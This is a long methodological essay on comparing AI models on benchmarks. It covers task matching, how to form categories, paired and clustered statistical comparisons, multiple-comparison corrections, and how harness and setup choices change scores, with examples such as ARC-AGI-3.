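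Chapman and Chapman proposed matching the tasks before comparing the groups. Matching only the average difficulty isn't enough. If all the items in one category have a difficulty of 0, Y scores 50% and X 73%. If half the items in another category have a difficulty of −3 and half a difficulty of 3, Y again scores 50%, but X scores only 55%. Chapman and Chapman therefore recommended matching the mean, spread and shape of the item difficulties, the reliability of the tasks, and the shape of the score distribution.

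They also recommended using only healthy people to do the matching. For AI, this would mean choosing items from A and B on which a reference group of other models performs about equally well, then comparing X and Y on those items. Including Y in the reference group could hide the weakness under investigation, because the matching might discard the items in B that are unusually hard for Y.

### Objections to matching

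*The complex interaction between anxiety and cognition*, a 2013 study, illustrates how matching works. It tested whether anxiety affects verbal and spatial working memory differently, using an "n-back" task in which people compare each item with one shown a few steps earlier. Anxiety had not produced opposite effects on the verbal and spatial versions, so the researchers needed to check that both were equally sensitive. They multiplied the variance in baseline accuracy by its reliability, which gave 33.36 for the hardest verbal version and 49.25 for the hardest spatial one.

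The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that the two versions did not differ in sensitivity, although the spatial figure is almost 50% larger than the verbal one. This is the borderline problem again, because a nonsignificant difference doesn't show that two quantities are equal.

True score variance, which is the variance of test scores multiplied by their reliability, is also a doubtful measure of how well a test discriminates. Chapman and Chapman proposed it for this purpose in 1978. *Limitations of true score variance to measure discriminating power* (2010) tested the proposal on simulated tests that varied in difficulty, reliability and length. True score variance explained only about 10% of the variance in the simulated ability scores, and how well it worked depended on the properties of the test.

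Tasks that are well matched in the reference group may not be well matched for weaker test-takers. *Evidence of Systematic Attenuation in the Measurement of Cognitive Deficits in Schizophrenia* uses n-back results from students, community volunteers and patients to illustrate how tasks that are too hard or too easy measure ability imprecisely, which shrinks the differences between groups. Two tasks could suit healthy people equally well even though one is far too hard for the patients. Similarly, tasks matched using strong AI models may not be well matched for a much weaker one.

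Matching tasks by difficulty can also change what a category covers. If most tasks in category B are hard, a subset of B that is as easy as category A leaves out much of what people mean by B.

*Some problems in the study of differences in cognitive processes* (Baron and Treiman, 1980) describes three problems, and a perfect match would deal with only the first, unequal discrimination. The second is that one group may be more familiar with the material or the task, which for an AI model could mean having trained on similar tasks. The third is that the difference may lie in a broader or narrower ability than the researcher has in mind. For example, a model that scores low on physics problems may have trouble with long calculations of every kind, or only with converting units, and calling it "weak at physics" would be misleading in either case.

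If Y's deficit is still larger in B after careful matching, that is some evidence of a specific weakness, but it is weaker evidence than a reversal because it depends on how good the match is.

### What a reversal requires

A general deficit can make patients worse by different amounts on different tasks, but it shouldn't make them better than healthy people on any. *Windows to the soul* describes a task based on this logic. A striped patch appears to have less contrast when high-contrast stripes surround it, and the surround disturbed patients' judgements of contrast less than those of healthy people. The review argues that when patients do as well as healthy people, or better, this is evidence against a general deficit as the explanation. The argument requires patients to match or beat healthy people outright when the surround is present. If the surround merely added fewer errors to a worse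 starting point, the result would again only compare how far healthy people lead in each condition.

AI models also differ in ways that one general ability doesn't capture. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives each model a single capability score, which predicts most benchmark results well, but it finds that some models specialize. It cites a 2025 analysis by Burnham that found a second pattern in addition to general ability. This pattern, "Claudiness", combines strong coding with poor vision and mathematics, and was common in Anthropic's Claude models. Such a model could beat a rival at coding but lose to it at mathematics.

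Treating a reversal as a difference in ability assumes, among other things, that each category measures a single ability. Suppose X answers 90% of arithmetic items and 50% of chart-reading items correctly, while Y answers 60% and 80%. If a "finance" category contains 70% arithmetic and 30% chart reading, and a "geography" category contains the reverse, X leads in finance by 78% to 66% and Y leads in geography by 74% to 62%. This reversal comes from the models' different skills in arithmetic and chart reading and has nothing to do with finance or geography. Wrong answer keys can also mislead, because they sometimes reward the weaker model.

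The other assumption is that two models of equal ability have the same chance of getting each item right. This fails if only one model has tools in category B, if only one has trained on tasks like B's, or if the grading software misreads one model's answers. Any of these could reverse the order even if the models don't differ in the ability the category is supposed to measure. Both leads must also be too large to be due to luck.

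A reversal between two models doesn't show which of them is unusual. Y may be weak at B, but V may also be strong at B or weak at A. Results from more models help distinguish these explanations. If Y ranks third out of 25 models in A and seventeenth in B, then at least 14 models that ranked below Y in A rank above it in B. If the other models mostly keep their order, Y is probably the exception. But the number of places lost doesn't measure the size of the weakness, because a small drop in ability can move a model down many places when scores are close together.

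### What one may write about strengths and weaknesses

People also use "weakness" to mean a low score. *EvalTree* (2025) sorts a benchmark's items into a tree of capabilities and lists as weaknesses the capabilities on which a model's accuracy is statistically low. Such a list can help a developer decide what training data to collect. But other models may fail on the same items, so the list doesn't show that the model is unusually bad at them.

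A writer should report the order of the models within each category, and write "especially weak" or "relatively strong" only when that order reverses between categories. From X and Y's scores, the writer can say that X did better in both categories, by 15 points in A and 23 in B, but not that Y is especially weak at B or that X is better at A than at B. From Y and V's scores, the writer can say that Y is relatively weak at B *compared with V*, as long as luck is an unlikely explanation and the two assumptions hold. The writer should name V, because comparing Y with X doesn't support the same claim. If the lead is larger in one category but the order doesn't reverse, the writer can at most describe a "possible" specific weakness, and only if they have matched the categories or can justify a common scale for them.

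## How to decide which tasks belong in one category

Ranking two models within a category assumes that its items belong together. If they don't, the leader may be ahead only because of the proportions in which someone mixed them. Suppose X and Y now have these scores in a category with some easy items and some hard ones:

| | Easy items | Hard items | Total with 80% easy items | Total with 50% easy items |
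|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 90% | 30% | 78% | 60% |
| Model Y | 85% | 40% | 76% | 62.5% |

If model X scores 90% on easy items and 30% on hard ones, and model Y scores 85% and 40%, their ranking depends on the mix of items. With 80% easy items, X's total is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78, and Y's is 76. Y leads by 2.5 points when half the items are easy, and the models tie when two-thirds are. Someone who sees only the totals of 78% and 76% can't tell that Y is 10 points better on the hard items, or that a new edition of the benchmark with fewer easy items could put Y ahead without any change to either model.

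Items can share a category if models rank in the same order on them, even if some items are much harder than others. If X led on both the easy and the hard items, it would lead in every mix, and only the size of its lead would vary. Mixing them is a problem here because the models rank in opposite orders on the two kinds. Equally difficult items may need separate categories for the same reason.

Evaluators can check a category by stating what its items are meant to measure, confirming that the items share a setting, and testing whether models rank similarly across them. If the rankings differ, the category may need splitting.

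### What the items are meant to measure

A useful definition of a category specifies what the model has to do, under what conditions, and what counts as success. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives such a definition for its benchmark of 100 programming tasks. An AI agent gets a short written request and works alone and offline in an unfamiliar codebase. It succeeds if its change passes an expert's grading program. Anyone could use this definition to decide whether a new task belongs, whereas the label "coding" would leave most cases undecided.

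Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks for *Measuring what Matters* (2025). They found that 78.2% of the benchmarks define what they measure, but 47.8% of those definitions are contested, as with "harmlessness". They also found that 61.2% of the benchmarks measure a composite of several abilities. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring each component separately where possible.

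A category's definition should also say what its tasks leave out. The AIME, an American mathematics contest, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's score on these problems would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. "Contest mathematics" would be a safer label than "mathematics" for a category made up of such problems.

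### Whether the items share a setting

Changing the setting can change which model comes first, even on identical tasks. In *GENEB*, Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov (2026) tested 40 models trained on DNA sequences on 100 tasks in 13 categories. Each model turned the sequences into lists of numbers, and a simple classifier learned each task from labelled examples of these lists. When they provided only about ten labelled examples per task, a different model came first in 8 of the 13 categories.

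One category concerned mouse enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase the activity of genes. With the full training data, Omni-DNA-1B had the highest score, 0.675, on a scale where guessing scores about 0 and a perfect model scores 1. With ten examples it scored 0.253, behind another model, SPACE, at 0.379. Pooling the two sets of results would hide the difference in the amount of training data, much as the mixture above hides a difference in difficulty.

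Answer format can also affect a model's score. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks require structured output such as JSON, and a model that knows the answer may still get the format wrong. They suggest testing formatting separately and allowing retries. If only some items in a category require such a format, it makes sense to score them separately at first and see whether the models' ranking changes.

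### Whether the items order models alike

Items in a meaningful category should produce model rankings that are more similar to each other than to the rankings from items in other categories. For example, if rankings from mathematics items are as similar to rankings from coding items as they are to each other, grouping the items as "mathematics" gives no extra information about how models will rank.

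Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, sorted 17 benchmarks by hand into Math, Coding, Reasoning and Other, then compared correlations within and between these categories. The median Spearman correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. (Epoch's notes on its method swap the two figures and count 15 benchmarks, but its summary and conclusions are consistent with the numbers given here.) The categories therefore carry some information, but not much. Benchmarks on different subjects also mostly agree, as one would expect if a single factor explains most of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation across ten benchmarks.

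The gap between 0.79 and 0.68 is also uncertain, because the data are sparse. Some pairs of benchmarks may have only five models in common. With five models, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation by 0.1, which is nearly the whole gap, and two unrelated rankings would have a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. A median over many pairs is steadier than the correlation for any one pair, but the same benchmarks and models appear in many pairs, so the errors don't cancel as well as independent errors would. The tested models also aren't a random sample, because people chose which models to run on which benchmark.

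Epoch's other main caveat is that two benchmarks can agree closely just because both include old and new models. METR Time Horizons, a benchmark that measures how long a task AI models can complete, has results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would put those two models in the same order. Fiction.liveBench, which tests understanding of long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other benchmarks.

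A wide range of model sizes also raises the correlations between tasks. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) analysed 19 subtasks of the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The average rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64, but it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicted. Before this adjustment, two subtasks that involve recalling facts from a structured list, one about penguins and one about coloured objects, correlated at 0.93, while a subtask on sports and one on working out who is lying correlated at only 0.11. The first pair could reasonably share a category, but the second pair has little in common.

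High agreement between model rankings doesn't prove that tasks measure the same thing. In *Benchmark^2*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 benchmarks in three domains. They count an average Kendall's tau above 0.7 as high agreement and one from 0.4 to 0.7 as moderate. Five mathematics benchmarks had an average tau of 0.69 with each other. The "knowledge and understanding" domain, which combines knowledge exams with tests of emotional intelligence and instruction following, averaged 0.73. Agreement was slightly higher in this more mixed group, probably because the larger models tend to beat the smaller ones at everything.

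Agreement between tasks is better measured on models of similar size and date that are close in strength to the ones being compared. Fewer models will qualify, so each correlation will be less precise, but a correlation from a wider sample can be precise without showing whether the tasks agree for models like these.

### When disagreement justifies a split

Chance can make two sets of items rank models differently even if they measure the same ability. Ledneva and colleagues ranked 11 of their models a second time with a more flexible classifier. On most tasks the new order was close to the old one, with a median correlation of 0.855. On one task about regulatory DNA the correlation was −0.08, because the models' scores were so close together that their order was mostly noise. If that task ranks models differently from others in its category, the difference is not a reason to move it to another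 category.

Random halves of a category are a useful baseline for deciding whether to split it. The evaluator divides the items at random into two halves, ranks the models on each half, measures how well the rankings agree, and repeats this many times. The halves differ only by chance, so their agreement shows roughly how well two sets of that size can agree. If the rankings on easy and hard items agree about as well, there is no evidence that those items need separate categories.

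This baseline can be low. When Qian and colleagues repeatedly redrew the items of shortened benchmarks, the resulting rankings had an average tau of 0.76 in mathematics and 0.58 in knowledge and understanding. Full-length benchmarks would give steadier rankings, but a tau of 0.7 between two benchmarks may still be close to the most that their length allows.

Rankings within a category may also disagree because the models are unequally prepared for the tasks. They often disagree when researchers test models as released, and agree better once every model has had the same training for the tasks.

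In *GENEB*, the top model comes first on only 20 of the 100 tasks, and 15 other models share the remaining 80. Counting wins exaggerates the case against a single ranking, because a tiny lead counts as much as a large one. On mouse enhancers, for instance, the top two models scored 0.675 and 0.674.

The category scores provide better evidence. GENERator-Eukaryote-3B has the highest overall average, 0.605 against 0.549 for a model called Enformer. It also beats Enformer, 0.648 to 0.586, at finding splice sites, the places where cells cut and rejoin copies of genes. But Enformer leads in three categories related to gene regulation. In one of them, which concerns where certain proteins bind to DNA, it scores 0.698 and the runner-up 0.647. Enformer was trained on measurements of how human and mouse cells use their DNA, which plausibly explains its strength at these tasks. When the ranking reverses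 across several related categories and the reversal has a likely explanation, it makes sense to keep those categories separate from the rest.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* shows how much the tasks in one category can vary. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that is not statistically significant, but their scores on individual tasks have a correlation of only 0.42. This correlation measures whether the same tasks are hard for both models, which is different from whether two sets of tasks rank many models alike. On 14 tasks the models' scores differ by 40 points or more, with Opus ahead on eight and Astra on six.

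Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain gaps that large. Each task score averages five runs, and given how much runs typically vary, the difference between the two models' scores on a task has a standard error of about 7 points. The choice of tasks probably explains part of the low correlation. Vrdoljak and colleagues selected tasks that current frontier models found hard, which removed many that both models would have solved.

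These 14 tasks show that the category hides real differences, but they don't show where to split it. Putting the eight tasks where Opus is far ahead in their own category would be circular, because they would have been chosen for Opus's lead. A split should follow a property people can identify without seeing the scores, such as the programming language or the kind of change requested. The same split should then also reveal differences in scores on new tasks or for other models.

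One possible split is by grading rule. Some tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* have "gates", such as a ban on changing the project's existing tests, and a run that breaks one scores zero. On a task about cancelling queued jobs, Opus scored zero on all five runs, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which ranks sixth of the seven models overall, averaged 75.6%. Tasks with gates test whether a model respects constraints as well as whether it can write code, which is a reason to report them separately. But only 14 tasks have gates, and removing the gates and the benchmark's other score caps wouldn't change the overall ranking.

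### Labels that promise more than the items measure

A category can contain a feature without measuring how well models handle it. In *Harder Than the Task*, Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026) audited 522 prominent benchmarks for six features of work in organizations, such as needing approval or relying on information that other people hold. The papers for 312 benchmarks (60%) mention at least one of these features. For 118 (23%), the paper claims that the benchmark itself includes one, but only 81 (16%) report a separate result for any of them. At least 37 benchmarks therefore claim to include a feature without reporting a separate result for any of the six.

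Suppose an agent has to get a manager's approval before buying something, and the benchmark reports only whether the whole task succeeded. A failure could mean the agent ignored the need for approval or chose the wrong product. An average over many such tasks can't separate the two, so calling it a score for "respecting authority" would be misleading.

Labels can also be broader than the tasks they cover. Of the 27 benchmarks described as including authority, 11 require the agent to follow a written policy, so "following written rules" would be a better label for those tasks. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) used a statistical analysis of which tasks' scores rise and fall together. The analysis put text clustering and text classification under different underlying skills, although people often assume that they belong to the same broad category.

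Researchers can measure the effect of one feature by varying it while keeping the rest of the task the same. τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, compares agents that do all the work themselves with agents that must guide a simulated user through part of it. Having to guide the user lowered the success rate by 18% for GPT-4.1 and 25% for o4-mini. These drops are much better evidence of the effect of guiding users than the overall scores are.

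The audit covers only organizational features, so it doesn't show how often benchmark labels in general overstate what the benchmarks test. A language model classified the benchmarks, mostly from their papers. When Barres and colleagues repeated the process for 40 benchmarks, 94% of the decisions about claims were the same in both runs.

### Narrow and broad categories

Narrow categories are easier to interpret and can reveal strengths that an overall ranking hides. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) ranks models by how often users preferred their answers. None of the eight Claude models in its data reached the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis.

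Narrow categories contain fewer tasks, so their scores are less precise. With 100 tasks, the 95% intervals around the scores in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* run from ±3.3 to ±5.5 points. Splitting the tasks into four equal groups would roughly double those intervals. Claude Fable 5.1's lead of 6.5 points over Gemini 3.8 Flash is statistically significant on the full set, but a lead of that size on 25 tasks probably wouldn't be. Dividing the tasks in many different ways also makes it more likely that the models' order will reverse in some group by chance.

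Counting tasks can overstate how much evidence a category contains. The categories in *GENEB* range from one task to 30, and a category with one task covers one dataset. The largest category covers histone modifications, which are chemical marks on the proteins that package DNA. Twenty of its 30 tasks cover the same ten marks twice, in two related collections, so they provide less independent evidence than tasks on 20 different marks would.

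A sensible default is to start with a fairly broad category in one setting and report scores for its natural subgroups beside the total. Splitting the category is worthwhile when the order of the models reverses between subgroups by more than chance would explain and each subgroup has enough items to rank the models. The broad score remains useful to anyone whose work has a similar mix of tasks. If 80% of a company's tasks resemble the easy items in the table above, 20% resemble the hard ones, and the company wants one model for all of them, X is the better choice even though Y is better at the hard tasks.

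## How to compare two models within one category

Suppose a category has 400 items. X answers 288 correctly (72%) and Y answers 272 (68%). X's 4-point lead could reflect greater ability, luck, or a difference in how someone ran the two tests. To find out which, an evaluator should:

1. Give both models the same items.
2. Use the same setting.
3. Score both sets of answers with the same rule and software.
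4. Run each model several times and average its score on each item.
5. Subtract Y's score from X's on each item.
6. Calculate an interval for the average difference.
7. Widen the interval if this is one of several comparisons.

### Same items, setting and scoring

Published scores for two models sometimes cover different sets of problems. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, because of infrastructure trouble. A model that solves 334 of 477 problems scores 70%. On all 500 it could score anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, so a rival with 69% on the full set might be ahead or behind. The remedy is to compare the models only on problems that both attempted.

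Settings differ even on simple benchmarks. Epoch looked at four programs for running GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. Their prompts were not all the same, and their default *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks each word, ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch tried different prompts and temperatures on OpenAI's gpt-oss, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, those differences could easily be luck.

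The setting matters more when the model works as an agent. An agent's *scaffold*, or *harness*, is the software that gives it tools and decides what it sees at each step. On SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%.

The company that hosts a model can also affect its score. Epoch found that some providers returned empty answers or cut long ones short, and that one ran gpt-oss at the same reasoning effort regardless of the level Epoch requested. If an evaluator counts failed requests as wrong answers, a model on an unreliable server will look less able than it is. Counting each model's empty and cut-off answers before comparing scores can help reveal this problem.

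The safest way to score two models is to save their answers and run one grader over all of them. Using the same grader doesn't help if it misreads only one model's answers.

### Repeated runs

A model may answer an item correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates this kind of luck from luck in which items the benchmark happens to contain:

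variance of the score = (variance between items + average variance within an item / K) / n

Here n is the number of items and K is the number of runs. More runs shrink only the second part. In Miller's example, the model's chances of success on the items are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Two runs then reduce the variance by a third and four runs by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds, and any further reduction requires more items.

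Each model's scores on an item have to be averaged across runs before any further calculation. Treating five runs of the same 400 items as 2,000 independent items makes the confidence interval too narrow.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero as a way to remove the noise with less compute, because it changes what is being measured. Suppose a model's chances of success on a set of true/false items are spread evenly from one-third to 100%. Its expected score is 67%. At zero temperature it always gives its more likely answer, so it answers correctly every item on which its chance was above 50% and gets the rest wrong, which raises its score to 75%.

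Zero temperature doesn't remove all the noise either. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, reran models that always picked the most likely next word. Answers to the same question switched between right and wrong from one run to the next in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases. At the top of that range, about 20 of our 400 items would switch between two runs of the same model.

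### Item-by-item differences

The *standard error* of an estimate is the typical size of the error that luck introduces. For an accuracy p on n items, with one run, it is:

SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

This gives 2.2 points for X and 2.3 for Y. If the models had answered separate sets of items, the standard error of X's lead would be:

SE of the lead = √(SE of X² + SE of Y²) = 3.2 points

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. Intervals made this way contain the true value about 95% of the time. Here the interval runs from −2.3 to 10.3 points, so Y might be the better model.

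But X and Y answered the same items, and the evaluator can make a *paired comparison*, which compares them item by item:

| | Y right | Y wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X right | 252 | 36 | 288 |
| X wrong | 20 | 92 | 112 |
| Total | 272 | 128 | 400 |

The models did equally well on 344 items. X's lead comes entirely from the other 56, of which X solved 36 and Y solved 20. If the benchmark happens to contain many hard items, both models score lower, but most of that effect cancels when we subtract one score from the other.

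Let b be the number of items that only X solved and c the number that only Y solved. The standard error is then:

paired SE = √(((b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²) / n) = √((0.14 − 0.0016) / 400) = 1.9 points

The 95% interval now runs from about 0.4 to 7.6 points, so X is probably better, though perhaps only slightly. If each model were run several times on each item, the difference on an item could be a fraction such as 0.4. The standard error would then be the standard deviation of the 400 differences divided by √400.

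McNemar's test asks the same question in another way. If the models were equally good, each of the 56 items that only one of them solved would be as likely to go to X as to Y, like 56 tosses of a coin. The test statistic is:

(b − c)² / (b + c) = 16² / 56 = 4.57

Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. A value of 4.57 corresponds to a p-value of 0.03, which is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the models are equally good. Calculating the coin-toss probabilities exactly gives a p-value of 0.044. The exact calculation is safer when b + c is small.

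How much pairing helps depends on whether the models find the same items hard. Miller gives a formula that uses the correlation between their item scores:

paired SE = √(SE of X² + SE of Y² − 2 × SE of X × SE of Y × correlation)

In our example the correlation is 0.67. If it were 0.5, X and Y would still score 72% and 68%, but the standard error would be 2.3 points and X's 4-point lead would be inconclusive. So a reader who has only the two scores can't do the paired comparison. Miller recommends that anyone who evaluates several models publish the paired differences, their standard errors and the correlations.

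An inconclusive result may mean only that the benchmark is too small. A true lead must be about 2.8 times the standard error to have an 80% chance of being detected. With 400 items like these, that is 5.2 points. Detecting a true 4-point lead with the same probability would take about 680 items.

### Items that come in groups

These formulas assume that the items are independent. Many benchmarks break that assumption because they include several questions about the same passage or the same question in several languages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get every question about it wrong.

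Suppose the 400 items are 100 passages with four questions each, and each model gets the same result on all four questions about a passage. X's 36 items then come from just nine passages and Y's 20 from five. The standard error doubles to 3.7 points, and the lead is inconclusive again. Real groups are rarely so uniform, but if the differences within a passage have a correlation of just 0.1, the interval still runs from −0.2 to 8.2 points, which includes zero.

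Miller's *clustered* standard error handles this by adding up the differences within each group before squaring them:

clustered SE = (1/n) × √(sum over groups of (sum of (item difference − average difference) within the group)²)

The correction for grouped items can be small or very large. Miller calculated standard errors for the scores of Anthropic models on three benchmarks, with and without the correction. It raised the standard error from 0.46 to 0.51 points on RACE-H, a reading test, and from 0.86 to 1.62 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error tripled from 0.44 to 1.34. McNemar's test also assumes independent items, so it isn't suitable for grouped ones.

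### The number of comparisons

If two equally good models are compared in ten independent categories, the chance that at least one category shows a significant lead at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Comparing many models in one category also raises the chance of a false lead, since seven models make 21 pairs.

The simplest correction for multiple comparisons is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. For five comparisons, each p-value has to be below 1% and each interval has to be a 99% interval. The interval for X's lead is then −0.8 to 8.8 points, which includes zero, so the lead no longer counts as established. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection against false positives. It compares the smallest of the five p-values with 5%/5, the next with 5%/4 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold.

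A correction for multiple comparisons should count every comparison someone made, including any they didn't report. If they chose one comparison as the only one of interest before seeing the results, it needs no correction. If they found a model's lead by searching through many categories, testing whether the lead holds on new items is more convincing than any correction.

Counting wins without intervals can mislead too. In an example from Miller with two invented models, Galleon leads by 2.5 points on MATH, which has 5,000 questions, while Dreadnought leads by 3.1 on HumanEval, which has 164, and by 2.7 on MGSM. Dreadnought wins two of the three benchmarks, but only the MATH interval excludes zero. Miller suggests that a careful analyst would tend to conclude that Galleon is better overall. I think that goes too far, because the other two results, though uncertain, still favour Dreadnought.

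### When the setting decides the winner

No interval can correct for a difference in setting. One example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals a model has to discover by playing. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the score compares the number of actions the model takes with the number taken by people playing for the first time. A score of 100% means the model finished every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

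The organisation behind the benchmark, ARC Prize, runs some models in two setups. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives these results:

| | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the developer's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | none given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Fable's November figure as 79%. With either figure, Fable leads Astra by about 10 points in the standard setup. But someone who compares Astra's 100% with Fable's 79% will conclude that Astra leads by 21 points.

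The two setups differ mainly in what the model can remember. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets a model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to keep. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. An earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, scored as follows at different levels of reasoning effort:

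| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted harness with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best score in the standard harness. The adapted setup was also cheaper. Its 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run in the standard harness.

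The results summary on OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the 99.9% score. News coverage, including that of Constantin's own outlet, compared it with the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. It is still far ahead, but more than a third of the apparent 92-point improvement came from changing the setup.

### An identical setup or each model's best one

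People disagree about which setup is fair. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's scores tripled when the setup kept the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations. The original low scores had puzzled OpenAI because the model had already solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI argues that agents work best when they remember what they have done. If a model's users normally have these features, testing it without them underestimates the results those users will get. Giving both models an identical setup may also favor one of them, because the setup may better suit how its developer trained it.

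The case against using each model's best setup is that the score then depends partly on how hard someone worked on the software. Epoch AI warns that customizing the harness for each model risks "hill-climbing", or adjusting the software until the benchmark score goes up. Zeng and colleagues' harness makes the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens and plan with it. This harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.33% to 95.35% without any change to the model.

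The scoring procedure also helped Sol. Sol played each game at one level of reasoning effort. If it scored below 80, it replayed the game at a higher level, and the better score counted. This is a reasonable way to find out what a system can achieve, but it would be unfair in a comparison with a model that played each game once.

Epoch recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and using the leading commercial products to find out what AI can do at its best. That seems right to me as a default, but when comparing models in their best setups, I'd add the condition that both get similar effort on their software, a similar budget, and practice items that are separate from the test. The ARC-AGI-3 results don't allow such a comparison between Astra and Fable because Faisal gives no adapted score for Fable.

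It is most informative to test both models, X and Y, in both setups. If X leads in both, the choice of setup doesn't affect the ranking. If the order reverses, the results support only the conclusion that X is better in one setup and Y in the other.

Differences in reasoning effort also make models hard to compare. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 leads an index of many benchmarks at its maximum effort, but ties with its rivals at a score of 62 one level lower. Two developers' "high" settings may use different amounts of computation, so choosing the same label for both models doesn't ensure a comparison at equal effort. Plotting each model's score against its cost avoids having to choose one level.

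### Formats that hurt weaker models more

The same format can also affect two models unequally. Hu and Frank (2024) demonstrated this in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, borrowing the idea from research on children. A child who has the ability a test is meant to measure may still fail it because the instructions are confusing.

Hu and Frank tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, each in a more demanding and a less demanding format. For word prediction, for example, they either asked the model what word was likely to come next or measured the probability it gave to the right word. For reasoning problems, the model either had to write the answer or only had to give the right option a higher probability than the wrong ones.

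The gap between the two formats was generally larger for smaller models. This was statistically significant in three of the four areas tested, but not for problems with a tempting wrong answer. The Pythia family of models mostly didn't show the pattern. Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten points during its training, and its abilities appeared earlier in the less demanding format.

For most of the tasks, the gap was measured in log-odds instead of percentage points, so differences in the models' overall scores are less likely to explain the pattern.

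These were base models from 2024 and earlier. Current models follow instructions far better, but format can still affect them unequally. In the MMLU-Pro comparison from the first section, Gemini 3.8 Flash led the weaker Gemma 4 26B by 17 points with ordinary options and by 37 with shared ones. Which figure is relevant depends on whether the category is meant to measure, among other things, how well a model handles a difficult format.

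### Scores near the floor or ceiling

When both models score close to 100%, they differ on few items. Suppose X gets all 400 items right and Y misses five. The exact version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.06, so X's lead isn't significant at the 5% level, even though X did better on every item where the models differ. A significant result would require at least six such items, whatever the size of the benchmark. Errors in the answer key also matter more at these scores. If 1% of the 400 items have a wrong answer key, up to four of Y's five errors may be correct answers.

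The usual formula is also unreliable for scores near 0% or 100%. For X's perfect score, it gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. A better rule of thumb is that after n items without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/n, which is 0.75% here. A perfect score also sets only a lower limit on ability, because a much stronger model would score 100% too.

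In the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 98.4% at both medium and extra-high effort, while in the standard harness those settings were 21 points apart. Extra reasoning may matter less when the model can remember its earlier reasoning, or it may matter just as much but the scores were too close to 100% to show it. The adapted scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. I also wouldn't conclude anything from the "high" setting beating "maximum" by 1.3 points.

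Very low scores have a similar problem. On the non-public games of ARC-AGI-3, the best verified score was 0.51% in March 2026 and 7.78% in July, so a ranking of models in that period depended on very little success. The low scores were also a poor guide to what the models could do in another setup.

On multiple-choice items, the floor is the chance score, and scores near it are noisier than scores near zero. Two models that guess independently on 400 four-option items will each get about 100 right, but mostly on different items. The standard error of the difference between their scores is 3.1 percentage points, so one will score more than 6 points higher than the other about once in 20 comparisons. Before comparing two low scores, an evaluator should check that at least one is clearly above chance.

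### Near-ties that hide unequal reliability

Two models with the same accuracy can still differ in a way that matters to users. For example, model A might answer 60% of questions correctly however they are worded and always fail on the rest, while model B answers every question correctly in 60% of its possible wordings. Both have an expected accuracy of 60%. If a user asks each question in five different wordings, model A gets all five right for 60% of the questions, and model B for only 8%. But model B gets at least one right for 99% of the questions, compared with 60% for model A.

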